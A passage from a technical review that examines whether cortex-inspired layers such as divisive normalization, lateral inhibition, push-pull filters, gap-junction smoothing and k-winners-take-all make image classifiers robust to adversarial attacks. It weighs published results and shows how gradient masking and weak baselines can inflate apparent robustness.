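Suppose an image has a busy patch with drives of (3, 4) and a blank patch with no activity, each with its own normalization pool, and σ = 0.1. The busy patch's output has length 1.00. If an attacker adds a perturbation of length 0.5 to the blank patch, that patch's output has length 0.98, almost the same, although the perturbation is only a tenth as strong as the signal in the busy patch. With σ = 1, the blank patch's output would have length 0.45, which is still more than four times the change that the same perturbation makes at right angles to the signal in the busy patch. Division does reduce the effect of a faint perturbation in a busy area, as the designers of such layers hoped, but an attacker can put the perturbation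 in a blank area instead.

This amplification can build up over many layers. In *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) studied the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in a network's output and the change in its input that caused it. Each layer in their simplest network rotates a matrix of activations and then divides each column by its length. The rotation doesn't stretch anything, but they proved that the Lipschitz constant can still grow exponentially with the number of layers.

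The proof by Soleymani and colleagues uses two nearly identical inputs. Some columns are exact combinations of others in the first input, but only approximate combinations in the second. With suitable weights, repeated normalization magnifies this difference until the outputs are far apart. They also proved that a classifier placed on such a network can have a comfortable margin on an image and still change its prediction after an exponentially small perturbation.

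The columns in this proof hold one feature's values across a batch of images, as in batch normalization. If they held one feature's values across the positions in a single image, the same formula would describe the division step of instance normalization, which computes its divisor from the image itself. But the proof concerns the worst case. When Soleymani and colleagues measured random pairs of nearby inputs instead of the constructed ones, the ratio stayed nearly constant as they added layers.

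They also tested a trained 56-layer network with batch normalization on CIFAR-10. Independent noise at every pixel did far more damage than equal-energy noise that changed only the strengths of the image's existing components. This fits the proposed mechanism, but the tests used random noise, not adversarial attacks.

Large amplification in a layer doesn't by itself make a network fragile. A layer's norm bounds how much it can amplify a perturbation. Liang and Huang (2020, *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*) measured these norms in networks trained with three adversarial training methods, and found them similar to or larger than those in non-robust networks. A training penalty that reduced the norms made networks slightly less robust. Robustness depends as much on the margin as on the amplification, and a formula for one layer gives only the amplification.

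### The test by Cekic, Bakiskan and Madhow

The most informative adversarial test of divisive normalization comes from Cekic, Bakiskan and Madhow (2022), in *Neuro-Inspired Deep Neural Networks with Sparse, Strong Activations*. They modified VGG-16, a classical convolutional network, and trained it on CIFAR-10. They replaced its first six blocks and left the later ones almost unchanged. A new block computes its output in four steps:

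1. It applies its filters to the input, dividing each filter's weights by their Euclidean length so that no filter wins merely by having large weights.
2. A ReLU sets negative values to zero.
3. The block divides the results, as described below.
4. A threshold sets the weaker results to zero. Each filter has its own threshold for each image, chosen so that 20% of activations survive.

If yₖ(p) is the activation of filter k at position p, the division in step 3 is

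zₖ(p) = yₖ(p) / [ σ · M_max + (1 − σ) · M(p) ]

M(p) is the average activation of all filters at position p, and M_max is the largest such average in the image. σ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance between M(p) and M_max. Multiplying the block's whole input by a positive constant scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the output doesn't depend on overall contrast.

Cekic and colleagues included M_max in the denominator to suppress positions that contain only noise. If the block divided by M(p) alone, it would amplify a nearly blank position without limit. With their σ of 0.1, the denominator is about 0.1 × M_max at a nearly blank position and M_max at the most active one, so the block still amplifies a faint signal about ten times as much at the blank position.

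All the filters at a given position share a denominator, so the division preserves the ratios between their activations. But it changes the relative sizes of activations at different positions, and so affects which ones pass the thresholds.

Cekic and colleagues also changed the training. Hebbian learning strengthens the connections of neurons that are active together, and anti-Hebbian learning weakens them. They added a term to the training objective for each new block, which the training tries to make as large as possible:

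L_block = average of the K largest activations − λ · average of the others

The term averages this difference over positions and images. It encourages a few strong responses at each position and discourages the rest. K was 10% of the filters, or about six in a layer with 64, and λ was 0.1. Training kept the usual classification loss and used no noisy or adversarial images.

The comparison network was an ordinary VGG-16 with batch normalization, whose filter weights were treated the same way. Cekic and colleagues attacked both networks with AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks. They then removed one component of the new blocks at a time and retrained the network. The table gives accuracy in percent.

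| Network | Unaltered images | Random noise, standard deviation 0.1 | AutoAttack, l-infinity 2/255 | AutoAttack, l2 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard VGG-16 | 92.5 | 26.6 | 10.4 | 13.9 |
| All new components | 87.3 | 64.0 | 21.5 | 27.6 |
| Batch normalization instead of division | 90.4 | 46.7 | 12.3 | 17.4 |
| No Hebbian term | 89.7 | 50.4 | 8.8 | 11.7 |
| No thresholds | 89.9 | 37.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 |

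The full version doubled accuracy under attack but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about five percentage points. It was still far from robust. It misclassified nearly four in five attacked images, even though the l-infinity budget was only a quarter of the 8/255 commonly used for CIFAR-10.

The improved accuracy on noisy images is good evidence that the network computes something different, because random noise doesn't depend on gradients. Cekic and colleagues also measured the ratio of signal size to disturbance size at each block. This ratio was clearly higher in the new blocks than in the standard network, and a common scale factor can't explain the difference because it cancels out of the ratio.

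Cekic and colleagues attacked the networks with a fast minimum-norm method by Pintor and colleagues (2021). The average perturbation it found was larger for the new network under the l0 (the number of changed values), l1, l2 and l-infinity norms. Attacks that didn't use gradients did no better than attacks that did, and Cekic and colleagues concluded that gradient masking did not explain the gain.

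These are the right checks, but they leave some doubt. The output jumps when an activation crosses its threshold, and the thresholds shift with the image, so the gradient can miss nearby changes in which activations survive. Cekic and colleagues don't describe an attack designed for this, such as BPDA with a smooth substitute for the thresholds. Such an attack might lower the 21.5%.

### How much of the gain comes from division?

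Replacing division with batch normalization lowered accuracy by 9.2 points under the l-infinity attack and 10.2 under the l2 attack. Under the l-infinity attack, removing the Hebbian term lowered accuracy by 12.7 points, and removing the thresholds lowered it by 17.8. The three l-infinity losses add up to far more than the total gain of 11.1 points over the standard network, so the components must depend on one another. The losses therefore don't measure how much of the gain is due to division or any other single component.

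The most informative result comes from the network without thresholds, which kept both division and the Hebbian term but was less accurate under attack than the standard network, at 3.7% against 10.4%. This is consistent with the derivation. Division doesn't change the ratios between filters, so an attacker's perturbation at a position survives along with the signal. Thresholds can then remove the perturbation if division has left it weak enough relative to activity elsewhere. No version used division alone, so the experiment doesn't show what division would do without the Hebbian term. Cekic and colleagues also report only one figure per version, without the variation between training runs, so a two-point gap between rows may mean little.

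In a workshop paper from the same year, *Layerwise Hebbian/anti-Hebbian (HaH) Learning In Deep Networks*, they repeated these results and varied the number of new blocks from zero to six. Each extra block improved accuracy under AutoAttack and slightly reduced it on unaltered images. They couldn't train a network with more than six.

The workshop paper also added a test on common corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, which are not aimed at a particular network. For comparison, it included a VGG-16 adversarially trained with a budget of 8/255. A selection of the accuracies, in percent:

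| Network | Unaltered | Gaussian noise | Fog | Changed contrast | Average over 16 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.5 | 32.4 | 64.5 | 23.0 | 53.0 |
| Adversarially trained | 78.7 | 74.2 | 29.7 | 18.0 | 63.1 |
| Division, thresholds and Hebbian term | 87.3 | 64.7 | 63.3 | 76.3 | 67.7 |

The new network's largest gain over the standard network, by far, was on changed contrast, where accuracy rose from 23.0% to 76.3%. Division probably explains this gain, since it removes changes in contrast almost completely. The new network did slightly worse than the standard one on fog. Cekic and colleagues did not report the adversarially trained network's accuracy under AutoAttack, so their comparison covers only corruptions.

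### Batch normalization is a weak baseline

The 9.2-point gap between divisive normalization and batch normalization could mean that divisive normalization helps or that batch normalization hurts. The two behave differently under attack, even though both divide activations by a pooled measure and Hadji and Wildes count batch normalization as a kind of divisive normalization.

During training, batch normalization subtracts each channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation, both computed over all positions in a batch of images. It also keeps running averages of these numbers for use after training (*Spooky Action at a Distance*, 2025). The divisor is then a constant that a perturbation to the image cannot change, and the layer is a fixed multiplication and addition. Layer normalization computes its mean and standard deviation from all the channels and positions of the current image,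 so its divisor depends on the input, as the divisor in a cortical model does.

Several groups have found that batch normalization makes networks more vulnerable. In *Batch Normalization Is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) compared networks with and without it on five datasets. They found that it reduced accuracy under small adversarial perturbations and under noise by double-digit percentages. They said their tests were enough to show a considerable disparity but were not a formal security evaluation. Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2021), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, also report that it improves ordinary accuracy but reduces robustness.

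*Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (Awais, Shamshad and Bae, 2020) includes the comparison missing from the work of Cekic and colleagues. Awais and colleagues trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 with batch normalization, layer normalization or no normalization, then attacked each version with PGD at an l-infinity budget of 0.02, or about 5/255.

| Normalization | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD |
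|---|---|---|
| Batch | 92.1% | 23.8% |
| Layer | 89.4% | 30.1% |
| None | 82.9% | 29.0% |

Under attack, layer normalization beat batch normalization by 6.3 points, but a network with no normalization did nearly as well as the one with layer normalization. Most of layer normalization's apparent advantage therefore came from the absence of batch normalization. The network without normalization also needed a lower learning rate, so normalization was not the only difference in the comparison. If the same holds for the layer by Cekic and colleagues, part of their 9.2-point advantage reflects the harm done by batch normalization rather than a benefit of division.

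Awais and colleagues blamed the running averages, which come from clean images and may be wrong for attacked ones. When they used the mean and standard deviation of the attacked batch instead, accuracy under PGD rose from 23.1% to 46.6%. They then designed RobustNorm, which divides by a power of the difference between the largest and smallest activations in the batch. On a 38-layer network, it raised accuracy under PGD from 20.8% to 72.3%, but accuracy under the Carlini and Wagner attack rose only from 12.7% to 29.2%. The two attacks limit perturbations differently, but such a large difference between the gains suggests that PGD worked poorly on RobustNorm.

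Two 2025 papers continue the research on batch normalization, which is not modelled on the cortex. *Admissibility of Stein Shrinkage for Batch Normalization* (2025) uses a classical statistical method to improve the layer's estimates of the mean and variance, and proves that the new estimates remain better than the standard ones under adversarial perturbations. In *BatchNorm Layers have an Outsized Effect on Adversarial Robustness*, Zeise and Vlaar (2025) examine how different ways of training these layers affect the result of adversarial training.

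### AlexNet's normalization and compact convolution

The normalization in AlexNet, now usually called local response normalization, is closer to the cortical equation. It divides each activation a by

(k + α · Σ a²)^β

where the sum runs over neighbouring channels at the same position. Ranjan, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Network Robustness against Adversarial Attacks with Compact Convolution*, tested it under FGSM, the one-step gradient attack. On CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed within a point of the baseline at every budget from 2/255 to 16/255. On MNIST it was lower than the baseline at every budget.

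AlexNet's constants help explain why so little happened. The network used k = 2, α = 0.0001 and β = 0.75, and summed over five channels. Even if all five activations are 10, the sum of their squares is 500 and the denominator is only 2% larger than with no activity. Unless activations are very large, the layer divides everything by about 1.7.

Ranjan and colleagues proposed a stronger form of division called compact convolution, which divides each patch of a layer's input by its Euclidean length plus a small constant, applies the filter, and then multiplies the result by a learned scale. They applied this at every layer and gave a mathematical reason to expect robustness. In an ordinary linear unit, the effect of an l-infinity perturbation grows in proportion to the number of inputs, n. The length of the patch grows with √n, so after the division the effect grows only with √n.

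The calculation is correct, but it leaves out the signal. Normalization also divides the unit's response to the unaltered patch by the same length, so the perturbation stays the same size relative to the signal. This is the same rescaling as in the derivation for uniform division, and it gives no reason to expect a larger distance to the decision boundary.

The results under FGSM nevertheless looked impressive. For the Carlini and Wagner attack, the table gives the average l2 length of the perturbation that the attack needed.

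| Network | MNIST accuracy, FGSM 0.3 | CIFAR-10 accuracy, FGSM 8/255 | CIFAR-10 perturbation, Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 31.8% | 14.3% | 0.277 |
| Batch normalization | 11.2% | 26.7% | Not reported |
| Local response normalization | 25.6% | 15.0% | Not reported |
| Compact convolution | 81.4% | 69.7% | 0.352 |

Compact convolution appeared to make the network almost five times as accurate under FGSM on CIFAR-10. Under the Carlini and Wagner attack, however, it increased the perturbation needed to fool the network by only 27% on CIFAR-10 and 4% on MNIST.

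Other figures from Ranjan and colleagues also suggest gradient masking. FGSM examples computed on the baseline network reduced the compact network's CIFAR-10 accuracy to 41.3%, while examples computed on the compact network itself reduced it only to 69.7%. A working white-box attack should have lowered accuracy more than the transfer attack did. A failing attack could also explain why the compact network's own examples transferred poorly to other networks, which Ranjan and colleagues interpret as a second form of protection.

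A second minimum-norm attack, DeepFool, needed perturbations averaging 55% of the image's length to fool the compact network, compared with 1.4% for the baseline. A CIFAR-10 image has an l2 length of roughly 28, so the Carlini and Wagner attack fooled both networks with perturbations only about 1% of the image's length. DeepFool had evidently missed much smaller perturbations on the compact network. The 27% increase may be a real but modest functional change, or a better attack may reduce it further.

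### Division in a model of V1

Two other projects added normalization to VOneNet, which Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex*. The network's front end imitates V1 by applying a bank of filters for oriented stripes and adding random noise to their responses. An ordinary convolutional network then processes the output.

Le Thi Nguyet's MIT master's thesis, *Investigating the Role of Biological Constraints in Adversarial Robustness* (2021), is about how components like these affect a network's internal representations of adversarial examples. One component, a "neural normalization" based on divisive normalization and lateral inhibition, did better under attack than batch normalization. The abstract gives neither the names of the attacks nor the size of the gain. The result agrees with that of Cekic and colleagues, but the comparison uses the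 same weak baseline, and the method combines division with another form of inhibition.

Cirincione and colleagues (2022), in *Implementing Divisive Normalization in CNNs Improves Robustness to Common Image Corruptions*, added a divisive normalization layer at the V1 stage. The resulting model, VOneNetDN, kept 99% of the base model's accuracy on clean images. Its accuracy on corrupted images rose by a relative 18%, which would take an accuracy of 40%, for example, to about 47%. The layer also made the model's responses to contrast and to surrounding stimuli more like those of primate V1, though not all its other response properties became more similar.

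The reported gain is for common corruptions, not adversarial attacks, and robustness to one does not imply robustness to the other. Some corruptions mostly reduce contrast, which division undoes, but an attacker can perturb the image in any direction that the layer only rescales. In the workshop paper by Cekic and colleagues, adversarial training even made a network perform worse on images with fog or changed contrast.

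Recent work on divisive normalization has focused on natural changes to images. In *Perceptual Alignment in Artificial Vision*, Hernández Cámara (2025) compared U-Nets, networks that label each pixel of an image, with and without divisive normalization in fog, low light and low contrast. There appear to be no published adversarial tests of a cortical divisive normalization layer from 2025 or 2026, so the AutoAttack results from 2022 are still the strongest evidence.

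## Do lateral inhibition and surround suppression help?

A layer that subtracts neighbours' activity from each unit's changes the ratios between units, which division by a shared pool preserves. It can therefore strengthen some patterns relative to others even without a threshold. In its simplest form it strengthens fine-grained patterns, which does not help if the perturbation is fine-grained too. Networks with more elaborate inhibitory layers have done better on noisy, occluded or badly lit images, but these tests involved no attacker. The clearest test with gradient attacks used a related layer that smooths the image, and the layer stopped protecting the network once the attacker computed gradients through it.

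### What subtraction does to a fine pattern

Suppose each unit in a row outputs its own input minus a quarter of each neighbour's input. These weights form the kernel (−0.25, 1, −0.25). If every input is 10, every output is 10 − 2.5 − 2.5 = 5, so the layer multiplies uniform input by 0.5. If the inputs alternate between 1 and −1, a unit with input 1 has two neighbours at −1, so its output is 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5. The layer therefore multiplies this pattern, the finest the row can hold, by 1.5. For a wave whose phase advances by an angle ω from one unit to the next, the factor is 1 − 0.5 cos ω.

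If the inputs now alternate between 11 and 9, a uniform signal of 10 with a perturbation of 1, the outputs alternate between 6.5 and 3.5, a signal of 5 with a perturbation of 1.5. The perturbation grows from 10% of the signal to 30%. A classifier that relies more on edges than on overall brightness would be less affected, because the layer also strengthens edges.

Inhibition across channels follows the same arithmetic. If four filters at the same position each subtract a quarter of the other three filters' outputs, the layer multiplies their average output by 0.25 and the differences between their outputs by 1.25.

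Later weights can undo the effect of fixed linear inhibition. If K is the inhibition and w a weight vector in the next layer, then w · (Kx) = (Kᵀw) · x, so a network without the inhibition can compute the same function by using Kᵀw as its weights. The factor 1 − 0.5 cos ω is never zero, so K can be inverted, and a network with the inhibition can also compute any function that a network without it can. As long as the next layer's filters are wide enough, the inhibition doesn't change which functions the network can compute. It can only affect which one training finds.

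### Thresholds, gates and repeated inhibition

A ReLU after the subtraction makes the inhibition irreversible. Suppose a unit has a drive of 10 and a perturbation gives each of its neighbours a drive of 1. If inhibition subtracts 2.5 from each neighbour, their outputs are 1 − 2.5 = −1.5. The ReLU sets these to zero, and later weights cannot recover them. But in a blank area, a unit with a drive of 1 has silent neighbours and passes its signal on in full, so an attacker can exploit blank areas much as with division.

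A gate multiplies a unit's signal z by a factor g(m) that depends on its neighbours' activity m. A small perturbation then changes the output by approximately

g(m) · δz + z · g′(m) · δm

The first term is small wherever the gate is nearly closed. Because of the second, an attacker can also change the unit's output by perturbing only its neighbours until the gate opens or closes. *Learning local discrete features in explainable-by-design convolutional neural networks* (Kaplanoglou and Diamantaras, 2024) uses a gate across channels to make the network's decisions easier to explain. It multiplies each activation by 1 plus its softmax share, a number between 0 and 1 that is largest for the strongest channel. Activations of 3 and 1 become 5.64 and 1.12.

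Inhibition can also run repeatedly, with each unit responding to its neighbours' current outputs. Suppose two units have drives of 10 and 6 and inhibit each other with a weight of 0.7. After one round, the outputs are 5.8 and 0, so the first unit has lost almost half its response to a neighbour that is now silent. In later rounds that inhibition disappears, and the outputs settle at 10 and 0. Units in sparse coding networks compete in this way, inhibiting each other in proportion to the overlap between their atoms.

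Repeated inhibition suppresses weak competitors, but it magnifies differences between close ones. With drives of 10 and 9.9, the same two units settle at about 6.02 and 5.69, so a difference of 0.1 becomes 0.33. An attacker could use this amplification where two units have almost equal drives.

### Surround modulation and push-pull layers

Hasani, Soleymani Baghshah and Aghajan (2019), in *Surround Modulation*, added fixed connections to half of the channels in a network's first convolutional layer. Each unit is excited by its nearest neighbours and inhibited by those slightly farther away. The weights come from subtracting a broad bell curve from a narrower one, over a 5 by 5 square of units.

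On 100 ImageNet categories, the connections raised accuracy from 41.0% to 43.8%. An extra layer of the same size with learnable weights reached 41.3%, or 40.7% with a ReLU. The learnable layer could have copied the fixed kernel, so here a linear operation affects what training finds even though it adds little to what the network can express. The gains seemed to shrink on larger problems, according to the review summary published by NeurIPS (2019), where the paper appeared.

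Hasani and colleagues then tested robustness in two ways:

- **Lighting.** They trained on photographs of toys under one lighting condition and tested on five others. Averaged over the six possible training conditions, accuracy under unfamiliar lighting was 48.6% for the ordinary network and 73.9% for the modified one.
- **Occlusion.** They trained on 1,000 handwritten digits, then covered parts of the test images with 8 to 15 random patches. Accuracy was 54.8% for the ordinary network and 67.0% for the modified one.

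Neither test involves an attacker. Their kernel also differs from plain subtraction. By their formula, it multiplies uniform input by about 2.3 and stripes that repeat every five units by about 3.2, but it nearly cancels the finest checkerboard pattern. It blurs the input at the smallest scale because the nearest neighbours excite each other.

Push-pull inhibition works within a single filter rather than between neighbours. A push-pull neuron combines one receptive field that a pattern excites with another that the pattern's negative excites, as *A Push-Pull Layer Improves Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) explains. The layer computes both responses, sets negative values to zero and subtracts a multiple of the second from the first:

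R = max(0, k ∗ x) − α · max(0, −k′ ∗ x)

Here k is the filter, ∗ is convolution, and k′ is a version of k with a different size. If k and k′ had the same size, one response would always be zero when the other was positive, so the subtraction could never weaken a positive response. With different sizes, noise can make both responses positive at once, so they partly cancel.

Strisciuglio, Lopez-Antequera and Petkov (2020), in *Enhanced robustness of convolutional networks with a push–pull inhibition layer*, replaced the first convolution in three standard architectures with this layer. They trained on clean images and reported better accuracy on several kinds of corruption. Bennabhaktula, Alegre and colleagues (2024), in *PushPull-Net*, used a trainable version in a 50-layer network and combined it with PRIME, a method that alters the training images. They reported a corruption error of 49.95%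 on ImageNet-C, a standard set of corrupted photographs, and described it as a new record for that architecture. Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Convolutional Neural Networks with Extra-Classical Receptive Fields*, let the network learn its lateral connections without labels and found better accuracy on noisy digits and noisy CIFAR-10 photographs. All these gains are for noise and other corruptions.

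### ConwayNet

The most detailed recent study combines neighbourhood inhibition with gates. Cohen and Gilmore (2026), in *ConwayNet*, borrowed a rule from Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off at each step according to how many of their eight neighbours are on. Each layer of their network computes its output z in the usual way, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. It also computes m, the average of the eight neighbouring values in the layer's input. In the simplest version, the final output is

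y = (1 − z) · B(m) + z · S(m)

The "birth" gate B peaks when m is near 5/8 and sets the output of a unit that is off. The "survival" gate S peaks when m is near 3/8 and sets the output of a unit that is on. Training cannot change either gate. Cohen and Gilmore call the mechanism lateral inhibition in a broad sense, because the birth gate can also excite a unit.

With their settings, a fully active unit has an output of about 0.52 when m is 3/8 but only 0.01 when its surroundings are empty. The gates therefore remove isolated activity in blank areas, which subtraction followed by a ReLU would let through.

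Cohen and Gilmore trained networks with and without the gates on images without pixel noise, then tested them on images with three kinds of pixel noise. The table shows the average gain in accuracy over five standard noise levels.

| Network | Images | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 2 layers | MNIST digits | 14.7 |
| Convolutional, 2 layers | EMNIST letters and digits | 32.8 |
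| Graph convolutional, 2 layers | MNIST digits | 17.2 |
| Fully connected, 2 layers | MNIST digits | 5.2 |
| Fully connected, 2 layers | EMNIST letters and digits | 0.1 |
| Wide residual, 40 layers | CIFAR-10 photographs | 6.3 |

The largest gains came from shallow networks whose first gates take their input directly from the image through a local operation. In the 40-layer network, an ordinary convolution comes first, so the gates receive only learned features.

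The gates' benefit also depends on the type of noise. On a standard set of corrupted digits, they raised the convolutional network's accuracy from 41.7% to 83.5% when random pixels turned black or white. Accuracy was 85.0% with or without the gates under shot noise, which leaves a black background black. Much of the benefit on digits seems to come from removing noise from the background.

Simpler filters can provide most of the same benefit. Cohen and Gilmore replaced the gates in the convolutional network with a blend of each layer's output and a blurred copy of its input. They also tried the filter of Hasani and colleagues.

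| Layer added to the convolutional network | Clean digits | Noisy digits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 76.4% |
| Birth and survival gates | 98.6% | 91.7% |
| Blurred input, 95% of the blend | 97.9% | 90.9% |
| Hasani and colleagues' filter | 99.1% | 86.7% |

The result for the fully connected network also depends on how long training lasts. The gain of 5.2 points comes from a comparison at equal accuracy on clean images, which required stopping the ordinary network's training early. When Cohen and Gilmore followed one network of each kind through 500 passes over the training data, the ordinary network became more robust to noise on three of four datasets, while the gated one became less robust. By the end, the ordinary network lost less accuracy to noise than the gated one on those three datasets. In a separate comparison of fully connected networks with equal training, the ordinary one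 reached 97.1% accuracy on noisy digits and the gated one 85.2%.

None of these tests used a gradient-based attack. The closest test pasted a bright square at a random position, with a pattern that wasn't designed to cause errors. A 10-by-10-pixel square changed 17.0% of the convolutional network's correct answers with the gates and 21.3% without them.

A weak result from an off-the-shelf attack on ConwayNet would be poor evidence of robustness, because the attack could use inaccurate gradients. The convolutional network's first gates normalize the image by its median and contrast, and the published method treats these statistics as constants when it computes gradients. For changes in contrast, the resulting error is several times the true gradient. In the fully connected network, almost all of the gradient passes through the gates. An attacker who treated the gates as constants would compute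 gradients of around 10⁻¹³ per pixel, compared with 0.04 for the full calculation.

### Contrast codes for poor light and weather

Some designs apply centre-surround inhibition to the image itself, as cells in the retina do. *Improved Robustness from Biologically Inspired Sparse Contrast Representations* (Stracke, Nimmermann and colleagues, 2025) blurs each image repeatedly and subtracts the average of five blurred versions from the original. This removes uniform brightness and leaves mostly edges. An optional last step sets the weakest values to zero.

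Five networks trained to label every pixel in daytime street scenes were then tested at night and in fog, rain and snow. All versions of the contrast code improved the results at night. Over all the adverse conditions in the ACDC benchmark, the effect varied. The table shows the average overlap between predicted and true regions, in percent, for ordinary colour images and for the best of three contrast codes.

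| Network | Colour images | Best contrast code |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+ | 23.6 | 34.6 |
| UPerNet | 25.7 | 29.2 |
| Mask2Former | 42.1 | 46.8 |
| SegFormer | 41.1 | 38.9 |
| InternImage | 72.0 | 68.4 |

InternImage was by far the best network on colour images, and the contrast code made it worse. Setting up to 60 or 70% of the code's values to zero, starting with the weakest, barely affected accuracy.

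The main experiments include no adversarial attack. There is little reason to expect protection, because the subtraction shrinks broad, smooth patterns but leaves the finest stripes almost unchanged, multiplying them by about 1.05. The final threshold could remove faint perturbations in smooth areas, but the nighttime gains appeared without the threshold.

### Why robustness to noise is not enough

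Random noise raises a classifier's score at some pixels and lowers it at others, so most of its effect cancels, whereas an attacker's changes all add up. In the earlier example of a weighted sum of 784 pixels, an attacker who shifted each pixel by 0.1 raised the sum by 7.84. If the weights are all 0.1 in absolute value, moving each pixel up or down by 0.1 at random typically changes the sum by only 0.1 × 0.1 × √784 = 0.28. With a margin of 2, this noise will almost never cause an error, but an attacker can cause one by shifting each pixel by 0.026.

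A layer can improve robustness to random noise without improving robustness to adversarial attack. Independent noise in each pixel contains fine and coarse patterns in equal amounts. A blur with weights (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) removes the finest patterns and reduces the noise's standard deviation by 39%, but it doesn't change a uniform shift in pixel values and hardly weakens a gradual one. An attacker who knows about the blur can build the perturbation from these coarse patterns, so a good result on the noise test doesn't rule out a successful attack.

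Plain subtraction with the kernel (−0.25, 1, −0.25) doesn't even help against noise. It makes independent noise about 6% stronger while halving a uniform signal. The improved robustness to noise in surround modulation and ConwayNet must therefore come from other parts of their designs, and the success of the blurred input suggests that smoothing is one of them.

One of Cohen and Gilmore's experiments shows how an average can hide a weakness. They replaced either the digit's pixels or an equal number of background pixels with random noise.

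| Convolutional network | Noise on the background | Noise on the digit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.0% | 74.4% |
| With gates | 96.3% | 60.5% |

The gated network has the higher average accuracy, but it does worse against an attacker who can choose between the two positions. That attacker would pick the digit for the gated network, leaving 60.5% accuracy, and the background for the ordinary one, leaving 67.0%. This attacker uses no gradients and has only two options, while a white-box attacker can use gradients to choose the value of every pixel.

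Better accuracy under noise is evidence that a layer changes how the network functions, as it was for the layer by Cekic and colleagues. But it doesn't establish robustness to an attacker, which depends on the worst-case perturbation rather than typical ones.

### Gap junctions and an attack that skipped the filter

Gap junctions are channels that let electrical current flow directly between neighbouring cells. In the retina they pull the voltages of neighbouring light receptors together, so they smooth the image where lateral inhibition would sharpen it. Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, built a filter with one model receptor per pixel. The voltage Vᵢ of receptor i follows

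C · dVᵢ/dt = −g_L(Vᵢ − E_L) + Σⱼ g(Vⱼ − Vᵢ) + Iᵢ

The current Iᵢ comes from the pixel's brightness, the g_L term is a leak that returns the cell to its resting voltage E_L, and C is the cell's capacitance. The sum over neighbours, with coupling strength g, pulls each cell's voltage towards its neighbours' voltages. With the stronger coupling that Yue and colleagues examined, the steady-state response to the finest stripes is about a fifteenth of the response to uniform light. They simulated the receptors for 300 milliseconds per image and passed each receptor's peak voltage to an ordinary classifier.

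The filter appeared to give strong protection on greyscale CIFAR-10 images. Under PGD with an l-infinity budget of 0.03, close to the usual 8/255, three architectures with the filter classified between 44% and 68% of images correctly. Compressing the images or reducing the number of brightness levels instead gave an accuracy of about 10%. Adding black and white specks to the training images raised the filtered networks' accuracy to between 69% and 85%.

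However, Yue and colleagues used the gradients of the classifier alone to turn the unfiltered image into an adversarial one, and applied the filter only afterward. The smoothing could therefore remove much of the perturbation before it reached the classifier. Even the crude form of BPDA that ignores a front end's gradient runs the image through the front end at every step.

In their results, the 50-layer residual network trained with specks classified 75.7% of images correctly under one-step FGSM but 83.1% under PGD, even though PGD took 30 steps and had twice the budget. This is a warning sign, because a stronger attack should have lowered accuracy. Their estimate of the distance to the decision boundary has the same problem. DeepFool needed more than ten times as many steps with the filter as with other defenses, but DeepFool also took its gradients from the classifier alone, so the extra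 steps may only mean that those gradients pointed the wrong way.

Yue and colleagues then rewrote the filter as a recurrent network with 600 time steps so that gradients could pass through it. FGSM and PGD now succeeded, and the perturbations looked like those for an unprotected network. The researchers concluded that gap junctions are "likely to mask the true gradient". They argued that this masking may still protect an animal, because the visual cortex sends no signals back to the retina. But an attacker with a copy of the artificial network can compute gradients through the filter, even if its designers did not do so during training.

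## What happens when only the strongest units may respond?

A k-winners-take-all (k-WTA) layer masks gradients on purpose, whereas the gap-junction filter of Yue and colleagues did so by accident. The layer keeps its k largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so its output jumps whenever one unit displaces another from the top k. Networks with this layer resisted ordinary gradient attacks but lost almost all their accuracy when attackers averaged over the jumps. MeanSparse, a milder threshold that briefly set a record on a public ranking, lost its gain to an attack that ignored the threshold when computing gradients.

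### How a tiny change swaps the winners

Suppose a layer has four units with activations of 5, 3.01, 3.00 and 1, and k is 2. The output is (5, 3.01, 0, 0). If a slight change to the image lowers the second activation to 2.99, the third unit takes its place and the output becomes (5, 0, 3.00, 0). The table shows the effect on a unit in the next layer that subtracts the third output from the second.

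| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 5, 3.01, 3.00, 1 | 5, 2.99, 3.00, 1 |
| Next unit's sum, with ReLU | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Next unit's sum, with k-WTA | 3.01 | −3.00 |

The sum changes sign at the same point in both versions, so k-WTA leaves the boundary in place but changes what an attacker can learn from the gradient. With ReLU, the sum is 0.01 and falls by as much as the second activation does, so the attacker correctly concludes that decreasing that activation by 0.01 is enough. With k-WTA, the slope is the same but the sum is 3.01, so the required decrease appears to be 3.01, about 300 times too large. The third activation also appears to have no effect.

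The jumps can also create errors. Suppose the next unit adds a constant of 1. In the ReLU version, the change moves that unit's output only from 1.01 to 0.99. In the k-WTA version, the same change moves it from 4.01 to −2.00, which flips its sign.

### The argument for dense jumps

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, took the view that accurate classifiers will always have adversarial examples, so they looked for a network whose adversarial examples are "evasive rather than eliminated". They replaced every ReLU in standard architectures with k-WTA and treated all the channels and positions in a layer as a single list. The winners are a fixed fraction γ of that list, usually 0.1 or 0.2.

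When two units swap, their activations are nearly equal, so the jump in the next layer is about that activation multiplied by the difference between the units' outgoing weights. With a smaller γ, swaps happen higher in the ranking, where activations are larger, so the jumps are larger too.

Xiao and colleagues also proved that jumps lie close together in a wide enough layer. Multiplying the whole input by a positive constant doesn't change the ranking if the units have no constant terms, so only the part of a change at right angles to the input matters. Let β be the squared length of that part divided by the squared length of the input. For an input with m values and a layer of l units with random weights, the set of winners almost certainly changes if l is at least on the order of

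(m / γβ) · log(m / γβ)

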